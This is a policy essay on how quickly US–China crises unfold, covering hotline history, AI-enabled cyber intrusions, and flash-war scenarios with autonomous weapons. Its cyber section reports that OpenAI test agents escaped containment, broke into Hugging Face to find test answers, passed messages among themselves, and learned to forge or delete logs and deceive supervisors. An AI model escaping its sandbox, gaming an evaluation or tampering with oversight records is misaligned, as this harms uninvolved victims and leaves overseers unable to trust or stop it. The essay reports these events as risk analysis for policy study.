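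Besides these obstacles, Beijing has reasons not to want to answer quickly. Freeman and McFarland's title refers to the view that a hotline is a seatbelt for someone who intends to speed. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to stop. If a call could quickly smooth over any collision, Washington might send more of them, and closer. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, says in the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* that Chinese leaders fear effective hotlines could embolden American surveillance near their coast. Michael Green, who runs the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Chinese "want us to be anxious and nervous".

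Some Chinese strategists also treat a crisis as something to exploit. In another chapter of the volume by Holliday and colleagues, David Santoro shows that recent Chinese military writing presents crises, and even wars, as controllable if leaders follow the right principles, with nuclear escalation as the main exception. On this view, a government that rushes to calm a crisis gives up an advantage. RSIS (2023), a Singapore research school, suggests that taking a call might look like giving in too early, especially if Beijing thinks Washington caused the crisis.

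Better technology and procedures can fix an inability to answer quickly, but not an unwillingness to. China's border with India suggests that the unwillingness is real. The two armies have at least six hotlines there that battalion and brigade commanders can use immediately. The Jamestown Foundation calls these the only Chinese hotlines that work for immediate crisis management. So Beijing can let fairly junior officers talk to a rival when it wants to. But those officers are discussing a particular stretch of mountain, while an American surveillance flight raises broader questions about who may operate near China.

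### Calls made and missed

In April 1998 the two countries' foreign ministers announced a secure telephone link between their presidents, the first crisis line between Washington and Beijing. It didn't lead to a prompt conversation in 1999 or 2001. American defence officials proposed a military hotline in the early 2000s, and the two sides agreed on one, the Defense Telephone Link, in February 2008. They added video to it in 2015 and set up a separate hotline for cybercrime in 2016.

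The 2008 link is mainly a procedure for scheduling calls. One side requests a secure call, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, although the agreement doesn't prevent officials from talking immediately. General Mark Milley, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2019, described his use of the link in a memorandum to the Senate, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. He had to request calls through the American defence attaché's office in Beijing, his only way of reaching the PLA, and they took "days if not weeks" to arrange.

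The table lists the best-known attempts at contact since 2008. Most entries are from Freeman and McFarland, the 2009 case is from the Fortune report, and the dates for 2020 and 2021 are from Milley.

| Date | Situation | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | US military calls | Nobody answers; officials talk about 24 hours later |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | Radio messages from the American side | The Chinese ship acknowledges them, then ignores them; apparently nobody uses the 2008 link |
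| October 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack | Milley asks for a call | Call takes place four days later |
| November 2020 | Follow-up | Milley asks for another call, 15 days ahead | No call |
| January 2021 | Chinese worries continue | The PLA asks for a call | Call takes place eight days later |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try their counterparts | No answer |
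| February 2023 | A US fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin asks for a call within hours | Beijing refuses |

The list makes the link look worse than it is, because routine calls seldom make news. Milley also spoke to his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in December 2019 and April 2020, when there was no crisis between the two countries. But quiet periods don't guarantee a call. Austin first spoke to China's defence minister in April 2022, more than a year after taking office, according to WSLS's *US Pentagon chief speaks for 1st time to Chinese counterpart* (2022).

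Beijing has defended its refusals to talk. After Pelosi's visit it cancelled three sets of military talks, and its defence ministry said this was justified because Washington had stirred up tensions (South China Morning Post's *China ‘justified’ in cancelling defence talks with US*). After the balloon incident, the ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

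Yet China keeps negotiating new channels after a crisis. The talks that produced the presidential line followed the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, and two agreements on military behaviour came in 2014, after a quarrel over hacking. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that the two militaries would set up more channels. Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a ritual. They think China values the negotiations as a way to repair relations, and that Americans mistake this for an intention to use the channels in an emergency. China's willingness to negotiate the AI incident channel will likewise not show that it intends to use it in an emergency.

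### Does Beijing answer when it fears an attack?

Milley's calls of October 2020 and January 2021 suggest that Beijing is more willing to talk when it fears an American attack. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese officials and scholars worried that President Trump would provoke a military crisis to help his re-election. Milley later told senators that intelligence about this fear had prompted both calls. His message was "We are not going to attack you" (Rev, *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China*, 2021). Freeman and McFarland contrast this with Beijing's silence in February 2023, after the balloon had been shot down. They suggest that Beijing welcomed the earlier contact because it thought American military action might be imminent. The Jamestown Foundation's analysis goes further and treats silence as a sign that Chinese leaders see no immediate threat of escalation.

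The rule fits those two cases, but the dates in Milley's memorandum make it less convincing. The defence secretary, Mark Esper, ordered him to make contact on 22 October, Milley's staff asked for the call on the 26th, and it took place on the 30th. The call confirmed a reassurance that Beijing had already received by other means. On the 29th a Chinese defence ministry spokesman announced that Esper had said, through military diplomatic channels, that Washington had no intention of creating a crisis (Zhang (2020), in *US says it's not mulling drone strikes*). Officials from both sides had also held a video meeting on the 20th, and a working group on crisis communications met on the 28th and 29th. Freeman and McFarland give some credit to Track II dialogue, the unofficial talks between experts and former officials, which had passed Chinese concerns to the Pentagon.

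The call may also have been partly routine. Milley and Li had agreed in 2019 to speak every quarter, and by October they hadn't spoken since April.

August 2022 is the hardest case for the rule that Beijing answers when the danger is high. China was holding live-fire exercises around Taiwan, and American officials compared the situation to watching two trains on a collision path, yet Beijing did not answer. It may not have expected a surprise, since it controlled the timing of its own exercises. But then the rule is only that Beijing answers when it feels afraid, and outsiders often can't tell when that is.

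What the caller has to offer explains the record at least as well. In 2020 Milley offered a promise that Beijing wanted and could hear without giving anything up. In 2023 Austin wanted to explain something the United States had just done, and taking his call might have looked like accepting it. Jiang's behaviour in 1999 also fits, since he took Clinton's call only after Clinton had apologised in public.

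Either explanation is discouraging for an incident that lasts a few hours. Even in 2020, when Beijing was worried, the call took four days to arrange. When the PLA itself asked for a call on 31 December, it proposed a video conference on 8 or 15 January. Its officers would not have suggested dates so far off if they had expected an attack that night. They feared what might happen over weeks, and the 2008 link was fast enough for that.

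American officials would also be mistaken to read silence on the first day as calm. If Holliday is right, the PLA goes quiet after any sudden incident because its leaders are still deciding, so its silence is little evidence of how frightened they are. None of the cases in the table involved damage that spread by the hour while Washington waited for an answer, so how Beijing would behave in such a case is unknown.

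### Has the system become faster?

Swaine thinks Chinese decisions have probably become somewhat quicker, smoother and better coordinated than in 2001. Xi has concentrated power, so fewer rival leaders need persuading, and officials have had time to learn from earlier crises. Insiders say senior civilians can now probably watch live video from the scene of an incident. Urgent intelligence can sometimes go straight to the top leaders. The system also reportedly puts more emphasis on standard procedures and on early contact at several levels.

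Most of this would have helped in 2001, when Beijing received five conflicting reports from Hainan. Live video might have made Prueher's hand demonstration unnecessary. But the evidence comes from insiders' remarks and simulations, and nobody has timed the new procedures in a real US–China crisis. Standard procedures might not shorten Beijing's silence if they require officials to say nothing until the leaders have agreed.

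The purges are the first evidence on the other side. On 21 September 2026 the Party expelled General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and General Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department (China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026)). Li held Liu's job when he took Milley's calls. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that after the Party expelled 33 more people on 29 October, only two of the commission's seven seats were filled. Xi holds one of them as chairman.

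This matters for Holliday's account, in which each stream of information reaches the commission through a different member. The chief of the Joint Staff Department brings the PLA's reports, and the defence minister brings what foreign embassies say. By 2024 the defence minister no longer had a seat on the commission, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and the Party has now expelled the Joint Staff chief. Aides can still pass messages to the commission, but a foreign explanation is less likely to get a hearing if no member is responsible for presenting it.

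A smaller group might decide faster but with worse information. Swaine writes that Chinese officers tend to delay or hide bad news for fear of punishment, and the purges give them more reason to be afraid. Live video only partly solves this, because it can show two aircraft touching but not whether a local commander had told his pilot to fly that close. Swaine also expects subordinates to avoid acting as negotiators in case they become associated with a concession, which would slow both first contact and settlement. It is unclear who would now volunteer to negotiate, as Zhou Wenzhong did in 2001.

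In *Why Military-To-Military Communication With China Won't Stop A War* (2024), Eamon Passey of the American Foreign Policy Council concludes that Beijing has become much less responsive under Xi. He gives no timings, so his conclusion is mostly an inference from the political climate. Since Xi took power in 2012, the attempts at contact in 2016, 2022 and 2023 have all failed, which gives Passey some support. But relations were much worse in 2022 and 2023 than in 2001, so those failures don't show how quickly the system can work when its leaders want to talk. Holliday thinks the worse relationship is a large part of the problem. In earlier crises both governments put the relationship first and treated each incident as a problem to clear up, and he doubts that Chinese leaders still believe this is possible.

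The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different stages of a crisis response. The case that Beijing now moves faster is strongest for fact-finding and reasonable for the internal decision. For first contact, the case rests on little more than a reported emphasis on early communication, and the known calls suggest that Beijing is still slow to respond. China's leaders may now learn of a collision within minutes and choose a position by the evening, but still not answer a US call until the next day.

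### American delays and mistakes

Washington can be slow too. Before asking the PLA for any call, Milley's staff had to clear its aims with the defence secretary's office. They also shared briefing papers with other parts of the government, including the State Department where necessary. In October 2020, the call took place eight days after Esper ordered it, and the Americans took four of those days to send their request.

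Washington also closes channels when it is angry. In February 2023 it called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to China because of the balloon, shortly before Austin found he couldn't get through. The next Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions, although the Pentagon insisted these didn't prevent talks. Private meetings in Vienna and Malta between Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, eventually helped restore contact, according to CSIS's *Don't Blink*.

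Swaine identifies two American habits that do particular harm in the first hours of a crisis. One is treating silence as a hostile act or deliberate obstruction, when Chinese leaders may not yet have agreed on what happened. The other is pushing early for a call between the presidents, because Americans tend to think the two leaders can sort things out directly. A Chinese president who has to speak before his government has settled on a position may protect himself by sounding rigid and accusing, and he will find it hard to retreat from those words later. Beijing's refusal to arrange an early call in 1999 offended Washington, but it may have prevented a bad conversation between Clinton and Jiang.

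Public statements can have a similar effect. Mulvenon argues that early American comments in 2001 made it harder for China's civilian leaders to question the military's story. President Bush publicly blamed the Chinese pilot on 2 April, and the next day the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, called such talk "more dangerous than the collision itself". The newspaper also welcomed the withdrawal of the three American destroyers as a positive gesture. This fits Swaine's observation that Chinese leaders pay more attention to what American forces do than to what American diplomats say. Beijing will probably discount reassurances from the embassy if American ships are moving towards China at the same time.

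American officials can also ignore a message they receive. In 1950 China warned indirectly that it would enter the Korean War if American-led forces crossed the 38th parallel, and Washington never asked Beijing whether the warning was serious. Swaine thinks American leaders might still dismiss early verbal warnings as bluff if no Chinese troops are moving.

He advises against assuming that an unanswered first call is a provocation. That advice is easier to follow when the damaged aircraft is already on a runway than when an incident is still causing new damage.

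## How fast an AI-enabled cyber incident moves

The attack by AI agents with the best-documented timeline so far was an accident between two companies. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the test. The break-in took a weekend, but OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until nine days after it began.

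After the 2001 Hainan collision, it was clear whose aircraft were involved, but the victim of a cyberattack may stop and repair the damage and still not know who caused it.

### Nine days to find the culprit

OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and by 16 July staff had closed the security hole, removed the attacker and rebuilt the affected machines. They used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. They then knew what the attacker had done, but not who it was.

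That same day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity in their own systems. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. It was only then that they connected the two incidents. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

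OpenAI has acknowledged that Hugging Face contained the attack before anyone knew who was behind it, but Hugging Face could protect only its own network. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that OpenAI took up to three more days to shut down most of its agents' unauthorised activity. The agents had first got around their safeguards 12 days before OpenAI discovered the attack. OpenAI had noticed an earlier sign around 26 May, when it saw agents leaving each other messages, but the managers responsible for handling incidents still did not know about this on 6 July.

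The size of the attack took longest to establish. On 26 August an independent investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, not the one or two that people had assumed (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, Washington Examiner, 2026). That was 46 days after the break-in began. By comparison, American officials took 39 days to deliver their explanation of the embassy bombing in 1999.

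Conditions were also unusually good because the two companies were on friendly terms, answered each other's messages, and could compare lists of stolen credentials. A government that suspected a rival's military would be reluctant to share such a list.

### Minutes to spread, months to accuse

Most of the available timings for other intrusions concern criminals. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, measures how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to others on the same network. In 2025 the average for criminals was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. TechRadar reports that the average was 65 per cent faster than the year before, and that in one case the intruder began taking data out of the network four minutes after getting in.

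Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found an even sharper drop in a different measure, the time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The groups saved the time mainly by preparing the hand-off in advance, which doesn't require AI. Only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025 involved such a hand-off, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher also writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions that year still came from human and systemic failures.

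AI laboratories can see more directly what their models do. In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state was using its Claude model to attack companies and government agencies. Fortune (2025) reported that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and made thousands of requests at the attack's peak.

This way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI agents did much of the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. One intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another case, agents collected login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic describes the people as "in the loop",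 but by the Pentagon's definitions they were at most "on the loop", since they did not approve each step.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how fast an average attack moves. CrowdStrike and Mandiant sell protection against the attacks they measure. None of the timings comes from an attack on a military network, which may take much longer to break into.

Victims take far longer to discover an intrusion than attackers take to carry it out. Kutscher reports that the median time to discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage. In nearly half of all cases, the victim first heard about the intrusion from somebody else. Some espionage tools stayed hidden for almost 400 days, but organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90, so by the time such a victim starts looking, the evidence of how the intruder got in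 is gone.

A hidden intrusion uses up no decision time because leaders don't yet know about it. When they find out, they may have to deal with the whole problem at once, perhaps during a crisis about something else. By contrast, the victim of an attack that shuts down a port notices immediately.

Public accusations usually come even later. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the 2025 campaign and accused the Chinese group about two months after detecting the campaign. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for attacks on its Exchange email software in March 2021, but the White House did not formally blame hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security until that July. Part of such a delay is deliberate, because officials may be fairly sure who was responsible long before they decide to say so.

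Of the five stages of a crisis, the incident stage covers the spread of an intrusion, and fact-finding covers detection and attribution. Containment can overlap with either stage. A public accusation follows an internal decision. First contact and settlement can't be timed because there is no known US–China negotiation over an AI-run attack.

| Part of a cyber incident | Time | Where the figure comes from |
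|---|---|---|
| Spread beyond the first machine | 29 minutes on average; 27 seconds at the fastest | Criminal intrusions in 2025 (CrowdStrike) |
| Full control of a company's cloud systems | About 3 hours | One intrusion (Anthropic) |
| Detection | 14 days at the median; 122 for espionage | Investigations in 2025 (Kutscher) |
| Containment by the victim | Within 5 days of the break-in | Hugging Face, 2026 |
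| Attribution | 9 days from the break-in | Hugging Face and OpenAI, 2026 |
| Public accusation | About 2 months; about 4½ months | Anthropic in 2025, from detection; the White House in 2021, from Microsoft's announcement |

AI has probably shortened some of the slower steps as well, such as Hugging Face's log analysis. The safeguards on the commercial models its staff tried first could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. The analysis did not identify the intruder.

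### Ordered, malfunctioning or hijacked

Leaders may correctly identify whose AI system carried out an attack and still not know how to respond. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

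There are already real cases of each kind. Anthropic linked one of the operations it disrupted to a Russian espionage group, whose members had set up the AI system and chosen its targets. In the Hugging Face case, nobody had told the agents to attack. In a third case, criminals stole a company's access to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who traced those attacks to the account would have identified the company, which was itself a victim.

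Investigators used to treat a very skilful attack as a sign that a government was responsible, because few others could manage one. Anthropic now says that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack, after seeing a lone activist and individual criminals run campaigns that until recently would have needed a skilled team.

The owner of a malfunctioning system may find it hard to prove that it did not order the system's actions. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the agents in the OpenAI incident studied how to forge, alter and delete records of their own actions, and that they could fake some of what their supervisors saw. If a military system launched an attack without orders and did the same, its government could truthfully deny ordering the attack, but its best evidence would be a log that the system might have changed. The other side would have reason to doubt the log even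 if it trusted the people who handed it over.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that such ambiguity could itself be destabilising in a crisis. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University identifies another source of delay, which is that much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. In July 2026, the people who understood the attack were security staff at two companies. If the target had been Chinese, American officials would have needed an explanation from OpenAI before they could give one to Beijing, and OpenAI did not have one until 20 July.

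Officials in Beijing at least know that such accidents happen. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, called the Hugging Face break-in a cyberattack "with no human direction". AI agents acting without oversight would rank very high among Beijing's concerns, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). But a Chinese magazine could easily accept that explanation when the victim was Hugging Face. China rejected the American account of the Belgrade bombing, and it might also reject the explanation that software acted without human direction if the software had shut down a Chinese power station.

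### When defence looks like attack

Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, described in September 2026 how automated defences could start a fight. AsiaOne summarises the idea briefly. One country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. With the gaps filled in, the sequence might run as follows:

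1. Software that defends an American network detects suspicious activity that seems to come from China.
2. The software responds by itself, and the response disrupts a computer system in China.
3. Chinese defenders notice the disruption. They may know nothing about the original activity, either because Chinese spies kept it secret or because criminals were behind it.
4. China retaliates.
5. American officials, who think their software was only protecting the network, see an unprovoked attack.

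The two countries' roles could just as easily be reversed. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes Chinese security firms and universities building autonomous AI agents to improve both cyber defence and offence.

Most of the danger comes from the second step. If the software only blocks connections and isolates machines on its own network, the other country has little to mistake for an attack. Hugging Face defended itself this way. A response that reaches into foreign systems is much riskier, partly because it may hit the wrong ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked through temporary systems and public services, so an automatic counterstrike against the apparent source could have disrupted bystanders.

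The last chance for a person to step in depends on how China decides at step 4. If an official has to approve the retaliation, that official is the last person who can stop it. The official may feel rushed, but can still ask what the Americans were reacting to.

If Chinese software retaliates without approval, a supervisor would have to notice the problem and stop the system between steps 3 and 4. Companies' current plans suggest this would be difficult. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that serious warnings reach staff within minutes. Zhang Jiaxin reports that OpenAI aims to notify the right people within 30 minutes of discovering a serious incident, but by then the average criminal in CrowdStrike's figures has already moved beyond the first machine. A military command would presumably staff its systems better than a company does at the weekend. Even so, if both sides automate, the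 last human decision anyone could rely on is the decision to switch on the automatic response and set its limits.

Jiang's warning that an exchange could escalate too quickly for humans to intervene therefore applies mainly when both sides have automated their responses. AsiaOne also cites experts from the two countries who think an attack on a nuclear command network could leave leaders with minutes to decide, though this has not yet happened.

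### Why victims have usually been able to wait

Scholars who study past cyber operations tend to be less alarmed. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations have rarely led states to use force. One reason is that gaining access to an opponent's important systems takes a long time, so a government usually cannot hit a target of its choice at short notice. Most operations also have limited effects, and because many stay secret, leaders face less public pressure to punish anyone.

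Public opinion may also help. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with comparable effects.

Taking time to respond did not make either of two past hacking disputes between Washington and Beijing much worse. The White House responded to the Exchange attacks in 2021 with a public accusation rather than force, and the 2014 dispute did not lead to fighting either. Once a victim has removed an intruder, it can often choose when to reply. Slow attribution can even help leaders who want to avoid a fight, because an ongoing investigation gives them a respectable reason to wait.

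AI may weaken one part of this argument. If preparing an attack takes months, neither side can improvise much during a crisis, but agents that can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours might shorten the preparation. It is unclear how much they would shorten it against a military target. The other two reasons depend less on speed, because a fast attack can still have small effects and a government can still keep quiet about it.

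Lonergan herself does not treat the record as a guarantee. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), she writes that bringing AI into the military decisions of two nuclear powers creates "new, potentially destabilizing risks". None of the past cases involved the situation that worries Jiang and Sisson most, a major attack on nuclear command systems while American and Chinese forces are already facing each other.

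### When waiting has a cost

Suppose that during a confrontation over Taiwan, American officials find an intruder in the network that carries nuclear warnings and orders. The intruder may only be spying, but the same access can be used for sabotage. The president might fear losing the ability to order a response. By Hermann's definition, decision time would run out when that ability disappeared, and the officials could not say when that would happen.

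Leaders could reach this position without anyone targeting nuclear weapons. Jiang (2026) warns in a May policy brief that cyberattacks on satellites or their ground stations could compromise nuclear command. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, which summarises his brief, calls for research into how weaknesses in private companies' networks could spread to nuclear facilities. An attack that its planners considered minor, or that nobody planned, might therefore look very serious to the victim.

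Waiting might be safer than it felt, though. Both countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines, so the loss of one network would not leave either of them defenceless. A president who knew this could take an hour to check whether the warning was real, but frightened leaders with poor information might not. Xiao similarly argues that distrust could lead a government to retaliate for what was really a technical failure.

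Attacks on ordinary logistics can also put leaders under time pressure. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which an AI agent played the attacker and adapted as the American players defended their systems. When the players left some logistics software unprotected, the agent targeted the information that planners used to schedule cargo and assign transport. CSIS concludes that in a Taiwan crisis, Beijing could slow American mobilisation by disrupting selected systems and corrupting data, while keeping it unclear who was responsible.

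This was only one exercise, but it exposes a gap in the Lonergans' argument that victims can take their time. If an attack is meant to delay ships, every day Washington spends on attribution helps the attacker. American leaders would have to choose between acting on a guess about who was responsible and letting the delay continue. The Lonergans' cases are mostly about whether a government retaliates afterwards, which is easier to postpone.

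### What leaders could still undo

Hugging Face could cancel its stolen credentials and rebuild its machines. Locked data can often be recovered too, either from a backup or with a key from the attacker. The two governments could negotiate over that key as part of a settlement, as they did over the release of the American crew in 2001.

A thief can return stolen data and still keep a copy, and deleted data may be gone for good. According to Kutscher, criminals increasingly destroy their victims' backups as well as locking the original files, which leaves victims to pay or rebuild. A government that destroyed backups in this way would give up something it could later offer to restore.

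The harm from false data is harder to classify as reversible or permanent. Technicians can correct a cargo schedule once they know it is wrong, but they cannot recover the week a ship has lost, and planners may not know which of their other decisions relied on the same records. Harm can also become permanent while leaders deliberate. A hospital with a generator can probably manage a short power cut, but patients may die if the cut lasts several days.

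A decision to stop might not take effect at once. In 2001, the American crew flew out the morning after Beijing agreed to release them. By contrast, once OpenAI understood what its agents were doing, it wanted them to stop but still needed up to three days to shut most of them down.

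## How fast a clash between autonomous weapons moves

Malicious software can cross the Pacific in a fraction of a second, while a warship sailing from Hawaii to Taiwan needs more than a week. The software in an autonomous weapon can choose a target in milliseconds, but the drone, ship or missile then has to travel to it. The pace of a clash would depend largely on how close the two sides were when it began and how many decisions they had left to software.

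Some autonomous weapons have been in service for decades. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) describes the Close-In Weapon System, a rapid-firing gun on many American warships. In its automatic mode, it shoots at anything it detects as a target, friendly or hostile. A similar system protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, and checks that no friendly aircraft is in the way before it fires. The US Navy's Mk 48 torpedo homes in on whatever it finds within the search limits its operator has set, and strikes without checking back with the operator. A person still decides when to launch each of these weapons or switch on its automatic mode.

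### How two cautious systems can provoke each other

Two autonomous weapons can start a fight with each other if they react to signs of an attack, and not only to incoming missiles. Suppose an American drone is watching a Chinese destroyer. The drone's software detects that the ship's radar is tracking it, classifies this as preparation to fire, and jams the radar. The ship's software classifies jamming as the start of an attack and shoots down the drone. An American ship nearby may have its own rule for responding to the loss of a drone. Each rule is defensible, and each system may have passed all its owner's tests.

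But neither owner could have tested the two systems together. American engineers can test the drone only against their best guess at the Chinese software, because the real rules are secret and an update can change them overnight. Kempkey and colleagues similarly warn that failures become harder to predict when different AI systems and people interact, though they call this part of their argument speculative.

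Human crews also misread each other, but they can ask for orders before firing, as the second Chinese pilot reportedly did off Hainan in 2001, whereas an autonomous weapon fires without human approval.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together.

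They traced the worst of the fall to a fund manager's program for selling E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no limit on price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts. Their programs were designed to hold contracts only briefly, so they resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster, even though every program was working roughly as its owner had designed it to.

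According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. The original program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

According to regulators, the main indices were already down more than 4 per cent that day when they fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* gives a drop of over 9 per cent in the Dow Jones index in five minutes, with losses of about $1 trillion, but that percentage includes the earlier losses.

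Explaining the crash took far longer. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), the two agencies published preliminary findings on 18 May and fuller ones on 30 September. They needed almost five months even though they had detailed trading records and legal power over the firms involved. Two governments investigating a clash at sea would have neither advantage, and each would keep its own software secret.

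The crash shows that programs can drive each other to an outcome that none of their owners wanted, but it is a poor guide to how a war would end. The five-second pause worked because all E-Mini trading went through one exchange, which could stop everyone at once. Rival militaries have no common authority that could do the same. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices that afternoon, but the sinking of a ship is irreversible.

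Prices also recovered partly because investors could make money by buying at low prices, which pushed the market back towards normal. After a deadly clash, much of the pressure is towards escalation, because the public and the armed forces may want revenge.

### A fictional war that takes under two hours

Price, Walker and Wiley, three American officers writing for the National Defense University, wrote a fictional account of how a flash war between the United States and China might start on 17 May 2024. Each country has an AI system, called EARS in the United States and AMAS in China, that looks for signs of attack and recommends responses. Neither system can fire weapons, but China has connected AMAS directly to its military logistics, cyber, space and energy systems, which raise their own readiness when AMAS recommends it.

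| Time | What happens in the story | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 4:35 a.m. | A Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship, which sinks with secret weapons aboard | People, apparently by accident |
| 4:45 | An American carrier group enters the area | People |
| 4:47 | EARS reports that Chinese logistics, satellites and power supplies are moving to higher readiness | Software on both sides |
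| 5:05 | AMAS reports a surge in American military communications | Software |
| 5:15 | American leaders order a show of force | People, on EARS's advice |
| 5:20 | Chinese leaders order a strike on American, Vietnamese and Philippine bases | People, on AMAS's advice |
| 5:20:07 | EARS warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike, which American leaders accept | Software, then people |
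| 6:24 | Both sides have stopped fighting, and millions are dead | |

Automation matters most before 5:15. China's systems raise their readiness without a human decision, and EARS presents this as a possible attack. AMAS then treats the American reaction as preparation for war. Still, people order every use of force. American leaders have 28 minutes between their first warning and the show of force, and Chinese leaders have 15 minutes between their first warning and the strike, but nobody in the story phones the other capital.

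Price and colleagues emphasize that both countries kept humans in the loop. They compare the leaders' trust in the AI to a driver's trust in a map application, which is usually right and whose reasoning nobody checks. After the war, the systems' makers cannot reconstruct the AI's advice because they had no time to update their tools for explaining it.

China's speed is the least convincing part of the story. In 1999 and 2001, Chinese leaders took days to settle on a position, but in the story they choose war in 15 minutes. The officers attribute this to Beijing expecting an American attack at any moment and to AMAS having already prepared the plan. That is possible, but the story assumes that the leaders trust AMAS and gives no evidence that they do.

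### War games from 2020 to 2025

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a war game, in which players make their own choices rather than follow a script. In its imagined future, China dominated East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to equally fast escalation.

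Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves. The United States began with a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system. China only watched as Japan and the United States then held exercises, with their ships' missile defences on full autonomy, near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims.

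China next followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then sank an unmanned cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew out of range. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

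Wong says it was "a different game" after a crew died. Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but the deaths showed that this was wrong.

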